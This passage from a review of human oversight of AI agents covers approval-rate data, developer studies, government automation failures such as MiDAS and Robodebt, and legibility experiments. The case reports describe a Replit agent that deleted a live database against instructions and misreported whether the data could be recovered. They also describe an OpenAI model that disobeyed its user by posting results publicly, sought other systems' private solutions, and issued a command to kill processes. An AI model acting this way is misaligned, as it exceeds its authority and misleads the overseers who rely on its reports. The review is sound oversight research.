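The agent also stopped by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it requested approval for an action. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

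In the sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, which is a much looser standard than having someone approve the action before it takes effect. Claude classified the calls, and when Anthropic checked some by hand, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for the most complex, so people were less involved in the work that is probably hardest to check.

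Only 0.8% of the calls, such as sending an email to a customer, looked irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions in the sample, and the percentage doesn't account for how much damage each could do. Agents that make many calls also count for more in the sample. For example, a coding agent may edit one file after another. Those edits are usually easy to undo, so irreversible actions may be more common among agents that do other work.

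### Whether agents could handle more autonomy

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its main evidence is that the longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in length in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was steady, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may have been learning to rely on abilities the models already had.

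But these figures describe only the longest turn in every thousand. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that an influx of new users and a return to ordinary work after the holidays may explain the decline. The length of a turn also doesn't show how well the agent did the work.

Anthropic also found that, in its own employees' sessions between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This could equally mean that the agent improved and people responded by stepping in less, in which case they weren't leaving much of its ability unused.

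METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't directly comparable with the length of a turn, because METR measured how long the work would take a person. A 50% success rate is also too low for a company to let an agent delete customer records unattended.

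The data show that some users let the agent run longer, but not that most users could safely do the same. Testing that would require giving more autonomy to the agents of randomly chosen users and comparing the results. The Decoder points out that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also argue that models can do more than people ask of them. All three companies sell AI, so they benefit if customers believe this.

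### Most prompts get a yes, but many plans get a no

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggested that many users were approving them by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers stop harmful actions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful. One reviewer stops nine of them and refuses 21 harmless actions, while another stops one and refuses 29 harmless actions. Both approve 97% of the prompts. The approval rate looks worrying mainly because Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

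Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. A plan is easier to understand than a command and takes little effort to change before the work starts, which again favours asking the data manager about the rule first. But the rejection rate may be high because people ask for plans mainly when a task is difficult and there is more to object to. The figures also don't measure how many of the rejected plans were bad or how many bad plans users approved.

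Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Some of these rules were very broad, such as permission to run any Python program, which lets the agent do almost anything such a program can do.

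A company that requires approval prompts can't assume that its staff see them, because some may have switched them off. An automatic reviewer gives those people a check they would otherwise lack, even if it is less reliable than a careful person.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode, in which an automatic reviewer makes most of the decisions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

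Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This doesn't establish that auto mode reduced the harm, because users chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database has good reason to approve each action, and Anthropic recommends doing so. The manually approved sessions may therefore have included more work where a mistake could do serious damage.

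The flagging could also create a difference where none exists. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and 63 in each contained serious harm. If the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally harmful. Auto mode sessions could be flagged more often if people left them running for longer, which would give the safety system more to flag. Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions in each group, so nobody else can check how precise the rates are.

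The result is in the same direction as that of the experiment with paid testers, which compared people and auto mode on identical commands. Anthropic could measure the effect on real work by randomly assigning willing users to one mode or the other and examining all their sessions, flagged or not.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Its published test data cover only Claude Code. In February, Anthropic had noted that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare it before releasing it. People no longer have that chance once an agent has sent a customer a badly judged message.

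### The shortcuts developers take

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Most had years of programming experience, and 12 used agents every day. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do.

The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They told it what it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and divided the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly. When something went wrong partway through, correcting the agent often failed, and one developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

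Most of their checking came after the work was finished, and they had developed four shortcuts for it:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the changes and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well.

Each shortcut can fail on the customer records. The plan might say "delete accounts with no login for two years", and a test might confirm that no deleted account had a login date in those two years. The test would still pass if the agent deleted three thousand active accounts whose login dates were blank. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is especially risky because the reviewer is least able to spot a mistake there. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and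 said every line "looked legit".

The developers had practical reasons for these habits. They found unfamiliar code slow to read, and whenever the agent fixed one problem, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. There was also far more code to review. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after they adopted agents.

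Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations, not laziness. That may be fair to the developers, but it doesn't make the shortcuts reliable, and the interviews can't show how many errors each shortcut lets through.

### Why people stop reading prompts

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked specifically about permission prompts. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

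Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. Yet 70% said they paid close attention to permissions. Some people apparently feel attentive without reading each request carefully, which is another reason not to judge reviewers by what they say about themselves.

Familiarity, deadlines and the number of prompts all made people less attentive. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Another, with three hours left to deliver some work, would release the agent's code without reading it, as long as it ran. Some people relaxed because the agent worked in an isolated environment, which is a better reason if the isolation holds.

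Respondents tried to save their attention for risky requests. About three quarters looked more closely when an agent asked to change or delete something or to gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. This works only if people can see the danger. If an agent deletes accounts every day, a request to delete the wrong ones will look routine.

One interviewee turned down several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed others, which its permissions allowed but the user hadn't intended.

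Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may approve out of fatigue or haste. This is a problem for Yan's suggestion that a system could propose rules based on a user's past choices. If the manager has approved fifty deletions without reading them, a rule based on those approvals would authorize more deletions even though she never considered the first fifty. A safer design might show her examples of the accounts the proposed rule would affect and ask her to approve it separately.

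### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 to test whether those who check an agent's code thoroughly also check its actions thoroughly. They asked each developer how carefully they reviewed the agent's code and how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review.

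Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Code review alone can miss what an agent did, because the agent can delete a file or read a password without leaving a trace in the code it produces.

The 61% figure may overstate the problem, because it includes any developer who often approved even one of the seven kinds of action without close review. Some of those actions may have been familiar and harmless. The share of all respondents who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

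Developers who knew about the risks tended to review agents' actions less closely. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The survey can't show which came first, and some developers may have learned about the risks because their own careless approvals had caused trouble.

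Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards than others. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave, while differences between types of work explained only 2%. A company that leaves the choice to each employee may therefore get oversight that depends more on personal habit than on the danger of the task.

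The three studies differ on how much people watch agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees rarely did, but 57% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 69% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. This may be because the interviews took place a year earlier, with developers who gave agents small tasks, or because survey respondents claimed to be more vigilant than they were. None of the researchers observed people at work, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

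Although 83% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. When asked what would persuade them to allow more autonomy, most wanted the agent to be more reliable, about a third wanted to see more of what it did, a third wanted firmer limits on it, and a fifth wanted to be able to undo its mistakes.

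### Whether people lose the skill to check

These habits matter less if the person can still spot a mistake when she looks for one. Sánchez's review found direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI in only one study. In that study, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues used records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies before and after the centres adopted AI. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, but the researchers counted only examinations done without it.

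The 19 doctors, all experienced, performed 795 of these examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell by six percentage points, though the true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 points.

However, differences in patients or season between the two periods may have contributed to the fall. Once the AI was available, the doctors may also have chosen which kinds of patients to examine without it. Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less thoroughly because they were used to having help.

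A Norwegian trial reached a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of 5 millimetres or more.

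| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once people work alone again. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The trial also couldn't rule out a drop of up to 24% in these doctors' odds of finding a growth after they stopped using AI.

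Evidence from programming is thinner. According to *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Balepur and colleagues found that coding agents helped people finish a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when they had to extend the program without the agent. Salerno and colleagues note that the participants were students. The result shows that they learned less about one program, not that they lost a skill they already had.

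Whether such losses fade matters to a company considering removing a reviewer, because it can reverse that decision fairly easily if her skill returns after a few weeks of practice. But the doctors in both studies kept performing every examination themselves, while a manager who only approves deletions may never pick out inactive accounts. The company could ask her to pick them out herself each quarter, before she sees the agent's list, and record how many mistakes she makes.

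### What the records leave out

A usage log can show that the manager clicked "allow", but not whether she thought about it. The time she took is only a rough guide, because two seconds is too short to check 12,400 accounts, but if she took two minutes, she may have been on the phone. Only a test with planted errors would show whether she catches mistakes before approving.

Logs can make good supervision look careless. Suppose a manager tells an agent at the start never to delete an account that has paid in the last ninety days. She may then have no reason to refuse any of its later requests, so her approval rate could be 100%. The log would look the same if she approved everything without reading it.

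Many teams don't have even this much information. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did.

Harm is even harder to count, because it often appears only after the session has ended. When the agent deletes the accounts with blank login dates, the log shows a completed task and an approval. A model that grades the session for harm would probably find nothing wrong, because nothing in the session shows that the customers were active.

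Anthropic faced the same difficulty with its million tool calls. It couldn't tell whether an agent's financial trades were real or simulated, or whether anyone later reviewed an agent's work. For privacy reasons, it also left out tasks that only a few customers performed, so its results might miss rare but dangerous uses. The records company is better placed because it can match each complaint or restoration request to the deletion that caused it.

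## Case reports: what happened where human review was removed or weakened

Most of what the public knows about failed oversight has come out through complaints. When enough people complain, a court, an official inquiry or the organisation itself traces the harm back to the decision that caused it. This kind of evidence can cover a mistake's effects long after an experiment or a usage log would have ended.

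Case reports also overrepresent failures. Suppose a hundred agencies stop reviewing their computers' decisions, and three of them harm thousands of people. Investigators will write about those three and not the other ninety-seven. Case reports therefore can't show how often removing a reviewer does harm, and collecting more of them doesn't help. For example, researchers have gathered 290 reports of agents damaging files, but they can't calculate a rate without knowing how many sessions went well. A good case report can still show how an error got through, who knew about it, and how much of the damage could be undone.

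### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Staff at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used to decide whether claims were fraudulent, and they were reluctant to find fraud. CSG, a consulting firm, told the agency that staff saw fraud findings as too harsh on claimants, and recommended changing that culture.

From October 2013 the agency let a program called MiDAS make many of these decisions. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, from a lawsuit by five claimants, sets out the steps:

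1. MiDAS flagged a mismatch, for instance between the wages an employer reported and the benefits a person claimed.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with ten days to answer online or fourteen by post.
3. If she didn't answer in time, it found that she had committed fraud on purpose. If she did answer, certain multiple-choice options led to the same finding, even if she said she hadn't meant to mislead anyone.
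4. It demanded the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount.
5. If she neither appealed within thirty days nor paid, it took her tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of her wages.

Staff could step in at nearly every stage, but a case could run from the flag to the demand for money without anyone looking at it.

A careful examiner might have caught two faults in this process. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not judge. The agency also spread wages evenly over a quarter when it had no weekly figures. If a woman earned $1,300 a week for seven weeks, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other six weeks of the quarter, the agency would spread her $9,100 as $700 a week over all thirteen weeks, and she would appear to have hidden earnings throughout her claim.

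The agency told Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the five, that she owed $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties because she hadn't answered a questionnaire, which it had posted to an online account she had little reason to check anymore. She also admitted deleting some of the agency's email notifications. Other claimants had moved, which was more likely because MiDAS went through old claims, some of them from 2007, according to Government Technology.

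MiDAS decided cases by itself for 22 months, though people inside the agency had doubts long before that ended. The same court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* records testimony from an agency lawyer that he recommended against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded". Staff eventually told the director that the system was finding fraud too often, and she switched off the automatic decisions in August 2015. They had noticed the number of findings, which a person on the loop can see without reading any case files.

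Many claimants took longer to find out. One learned of a December 2014 finding in 2016, when the government intercepted his tax refund. According to a federal appeals court's 2023 ruling, published by FindLaw, the four remaining plaintiffs did not lose money until months or years after the agency sent its notices. The court counted this delay in the agency's favour because it left time to appeal. But the delay could help only claimants who knew about the finding, and the thirty days to appeal had usually passed by the time these claimants said they found out.

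### What the investigators added

Michigan later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share the state reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

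The 85% error rate for MiDAS is the state's final count. The 93% given in many accounts comes from an earlier, partial review of 22,427 cases, which the Associated Press (2017) reported that January.

A reversal didn't always mean the person had done nothing wrong. Most people whose findings the state reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended fraud. In other cases the state lacked evidence. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), findings based on averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals made by May 2017 in cases with some staff involvement. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often didn't. Two of the five people who sued later signed settlements admitting fraud.

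The gap between 85% and 44% could mean that investigators caught errors or that they received stronger cases, because the state didn't assign cases at random. If they received the same mix as MiDAS, with 85 of every 100 accusations wrong, they must have dropped at least about 73 of those 85, or 86%, to end up with findings that were only 44% wrong. If MiDAS instead sent them the stronger cases, and only 44% of those were wrong to begin with, they may have caught no errors.

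There are reasons to doubt the higher estimate. Staff who decided a case could use the same rules as MiDAS, and would then repeat its mistakes. Their involvement could also be slight. An agency witness said that an examiner had decided the case of Kristen Mendyk, another of the five. According to the log, MiDAS moved her case from "pending" to "closed" within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An employee had apparently done no more than open the case.

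CSG had suggested a middle course, in which MiDAS would recommend a decision and an examiner would review it. The examiner would have needed a manager's approval to reject the recommendation, but not to accept it. That is an odd design for a safeguard, because it makes accepting the machine's answer easier and so adds to any automation bias the examiner already has.

By August 2017 the state was refunding more than $20.8 million. A $20 million settlement followed for people who had sued as a group, and the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says they waited nearly nine years for it. These compensating actions return the money, but they can't undo a bankruptcy or give someone back the years she spent with a fraud finding against her. Since August 2015 only trained staff have decided fraud cases, and a later state law forbids fraud findings based solely on computer-identified mismatches.

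### Robodebt

Australia made the averaging mistake on a larger scale. Government staff had previously checked mismatches between a welfare recipient's reported income and her tax records, and could ask an employer for pay details. Under the scheme now known as Robodebt, which began in 2015, a computer divided her annual income by 26 and compared the result with what she had reported each fortnight. Someone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could easily appear to owe money. According to Information Age, the computer raised debts automatically from these comparisons, and 526,000 people received debt notices.

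The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry set up in 2022, found that the scheme was inaccurate and unlawful. Its final report, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

In November 2014, before Robodebt began, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the legal magazine LSJ. The Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was designing the scheme. Robodebt was drawing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it running for nearly three more years. In November 2019 it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) sets out.

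The ability to stop a system protects people only if the person in charge is willing to use it. Michigan's director acted once her staff warned her about the number of findings, but that willingness was missing in this case.

Refunds couldn't fully repair the damage here either. The Commission noted that people had taken out loans, run up credit cards and emptied their pension savings to pay debts they didn't owe.

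The Commission's 56 recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, it also wanted people to have a clear way to challenge such decisions, and independent experts to be able to inspect the rules behind them. The scheme needed someone who could ask for payslips, and someone who could refuse to use averaging at all. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the inquiry's main message as "There should have been a human in the loop", which is too simple because a clerk who checked only the division would have approved every unlawful debt.

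Neither system used modern AI. Sun says that Robodebt wasn't technically an AI system, and the Michigan court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Both cases are still relevant because the harm didn't depend on how the computer reached its answer. It came from applying one mistake to thousands of people, notifying them in ways they missed or misunderstood, and leaving them to prove it wrong. An AI agent could do all of this too, and a language model's mistakes are harder to predict than those of fixed rules. Anyone who read MiDAS's rules could have predicted that it would label people as fraudsters if they missed the questionnaire.

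### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Developers usually test changes on a separate copy of a database before changing the live one. Lemkin's agent could change the live database directly, and he relied on telling it not to make changes without his permission. He reported that it deleted the live data anyway. He noticed soon afterwards and asked the agent whether he could recover the data. It told him he couldn't, but he tried and got the data back.

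The deletion was therefore reversible, but the agent's account of it wasn't legible, and if he had believed it, he would have lost data that the system had kept. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Separating them is a better safeguard than a firmer instruction because it works even when the agent ignores its instructions. The evidence is mainly one customer's public account, though the company accepted that the deletion happened.

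### OpenAI's long-running model

Human review can also disappear without anyone choosing to remove it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this happening with a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but the new model tended to keep going. Nobody had designed the earlier models' stopping as an approval step, but it worked like one because it left the next decision to a person.

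In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. Its user had told it to post the results only to the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions, which told entrants to post to a public website. In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve.

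OpenAI says it closed the public post quickly, but other contestants had already read it. Six successive record-setting entries cite the method. The leak did no obvious harm and arguably helped the contest. If the post had contained customers' data or a trade secret, closing it would still have been too late.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and made four changes:

- It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
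- It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.
- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious breach of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

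This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI gives no numbers for the replay and notes that the model wouldn't necessarily attempt the same thing twice. Some of the "low-severity" misses also look more serious than that label suggests. In one, the model issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it could run. OpenAI seems to have graded that miss by its actual outcome, but a company deciding how much to trust the monitor would want to know how much harm the command nearly caused.

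With the monitor, the user also still has to make the hardest decision, in effect through an approval prompt. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. If most alerts are false, users may learn to click "continue", as people do with ordinary prompts. OpenAI doesn't report how often users resumed sessions they should have stopped.

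### A company that brought people back

Customer service failures are usually milder. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that an AI assistant was handling most of its customer service chats, work that would otherwise have taken hundreds of people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, while the assistant continued to answer most questions.

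Klarna changed course more than a year after the announcement. Poor service is easy to miss, since a customer who gives up on a chat may never say why. Klarna could fix the problem fairly easily by hiring new staff, although they would need time to learn what the previous staff had known. The case is weak evidence about AI in general because it consists largely of one executive's remarks, and Klarna has not shown how far quality fell or how much of the decline the assistant caused.

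### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying to measure how well an AI system renews prescriptions before it removes doctors from the process. In January 2026 the state let Doctronic, a health technology company, begin using AI to renew clinicians' prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The list excludes injectables and drugs for pain and ADHD. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it wouldn't intervene.

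For now a doctor reviews the AI's decisions, but accounts differ on how long that will last. Fortune (2026) and Medical Economics (2026) say that doctors must check the first 250 renewals in each category of drug. Healthesystems and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) say that they must check the first 250 patients altogether. This matters because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs is little more than one per drug.

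Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in this first phase after seven months. It gives results from the first five months and describes the sample as small. The table applies the reported percentages to 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Requests out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
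| First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Neither doctor approved | 22 |
| **AI passed the request to a doctor** | **280** |
| Doctor agreed that this was right | 193 |
| Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

Before the pilot's results came out, Doctronic said its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. In the pilot, the first doctor agreed with 91% of the system's recommended renewals. The figure rises to 97% under a more generous count that requires approval from only one of two doctors. But a doctor who asks for more information isn't necessarily saying the renewal would be dangerous, and the results don't show how many of the 22 unapproved renewals could have hurt someone.

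Doctronic's own doctors made these judgments, using the information the AI had gathered for each renewal. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor might not know to ask about it. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health records, which would provide a second source of information. The state has also begun an independent review.

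Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, says the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how often doctors found it too cautious. That could spare patients a needless wait. If Doctronic loosens the system, some of the 87 requests will go through automatically, but some of the 193 may too. The company would need to measure the system again, because the first-phase results come from the version before the change.

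In the next phase, according to Fierce Healthcare, the company will check a 10% sample. That sample can show whether the error rate is rising, but it doesn't protect the other 90% of patients. No one can take back a tablet after the patient has swallowed it, though renewals of 30 to 90 days limit how long a mistake can last.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April the board called on the state to suspend it immediately. The state kept the pilot going and set up a joint working group with the board. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October Utah had pilots with four companies, and two large health systems had signed on.

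### Were these removals premature?

The table applies the three-part test for premature removal to each case. One bad answer is enough.

| Case | Was review still worth its cost? | Had anyone measured the errors? | Was review hard to bring back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Probably | Apparently not | No, trained staff took over again |
| Robodebt | Yes, if reviewers could ask for payslips | Apparently not | Unclear |
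| Replit | Probably, for deletions | Unknown | No |
| OpenAI | Unclear | Partly, but the tests missed this behaviour | No, the company paused access |
| Klarna | Its chief executive came to think so | Nothing published | Partly, it had to recruit |
| Utah | Not yet known | In progress | No, doctors are still reviewing |

Michigan is the clearest failure. A check of twenty randomly chosen computer-made findings would have turned up about seventeen that the state later had to reverse. The cost of checking probably didn't justify skipping it. Refunds averaged roughly $470 for each reversed finding, so a reviewer who caught half of the wrong ones would have saved claimants about $200 per case reviewed, enough to pay for an hour or more of her time. But raising revenue was one of the reasons Michigan built MiDAS, and the agency may have judged the cost differently because it collected the penalties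 while claimants bore the loss.

A test like this is easy to apply after a failure, because an investigator who knows that a system failed will nearly always conclude that someone should have measured it better. Utah is the only case here in which anyone can apply the test before the doctors step back, and by that test the state should wait. Even if doctors had found no dangerous renewals among the first 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

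OpenAI's case shows a difficulty with the condition about measurement. Taken literally, the condition would forbid the company to let the model work unattended until someone had measured how it behaves unattended. A company can avoid this problem by starting with a small, closely monitored trial that it can stop, and treating the trial as the measurement. OpenAI did roughly this, and its losses were small. But the post it couldn't take back shows that a limited trial should also limit what the agent can reach.

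The test is less useful for Robodebt, where officials had legal advice and then years of complaints. They might have disregarded better measurements as they did the advice. If the records company plans to restore its prompts once errors reach a set rate, it should give that decision to someone who doesn't have to defend removing them.

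## Experiments on making decisions legible

A reviewer can read everything on her screen and still approve a harmful action if the screen leaves out what matters. To judge a request to delete customer records, the manager has to know which accounts would be deleted, which of them are unusual, what the agent assumed, and how long the company could still restore them afterward. A designer can show her a plan before work starts, a preview of the effects, a record of the agent's actions, its reasons, or its confidence. All of these take time to read and can mislead her.

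In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call outputs legible to people if people accept the correct ones and aren't fooled by wrong ones that look similar. Suppose a new screen raises the share of good deletions that managers approve from 80% to 90%, and the share of bad ones from 50% to 60%. The new screen is more persuasive, but managers now stop fewer bad deletions. An experiment therefore has to measure what people do when the system is wrong as well as when it is right.

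### Reasons and confidence scores

A stated reason briefly explains why a system recommends something, such as "these customers haven't logged in for two years". It takes longer to read than the recommendation alone, but it may help the reader catch a bad recommendation if the reason looks wrong.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They recruited 1,626 people online, then screened some out. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. An AI recommended an answer to each question. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Some participants saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. Others also saw reasons, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written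 argument for the logic questions.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw its reasons were right 88%. Showing the reasons made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, the reasons made people more willing to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so they improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong.

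Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its reasons did about five points better than those who saw only the score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task, and so learned to rely on it less.

Part of the problem is that people can usually find a plausible reason for a wrong answer. For the logic questions, one researcher wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. "No login for two years" likewise sounds like a good reason to delete every account on the agent's list, even those with a missing login date.

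The researchers also tried adding a counter-argument whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers were no more accurate. They could doubt the AI's answer without knowing which other answer was right. Doubt is more useful to a manager, because she can hold a deletion while someone checks it.

A confidence score takes almost no time to read and can direct people's attention to likely mistakes. For each kind of review, the AI made eight mistakes on fifty reviews, and someone who checked only the 25 where it was least confident would have seen seven of them. But the researchers first had to adjust the scores, because the raw ones were a poor guide to how often the model was right. They also didn't test a version without a score, so their study can't show how much the score helped.

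A confidence score also reflects only the uncertainty a model registers, so it can be high even when the model relies on a wrong assumption. An agent that treats a blank login date as proof of inactivity could assign a very high confidence score to deleting the 3,000 imported accounts.

### Making people think before they see the answer

If people accept plausible advice too easily, a designer could make them form their own view first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals.

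Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think. They chose an answer before seeing the advice, waited thirty seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it. The table shows how well people picked the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Designs that made people think first |
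|---|---|---|---|
| Right, across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

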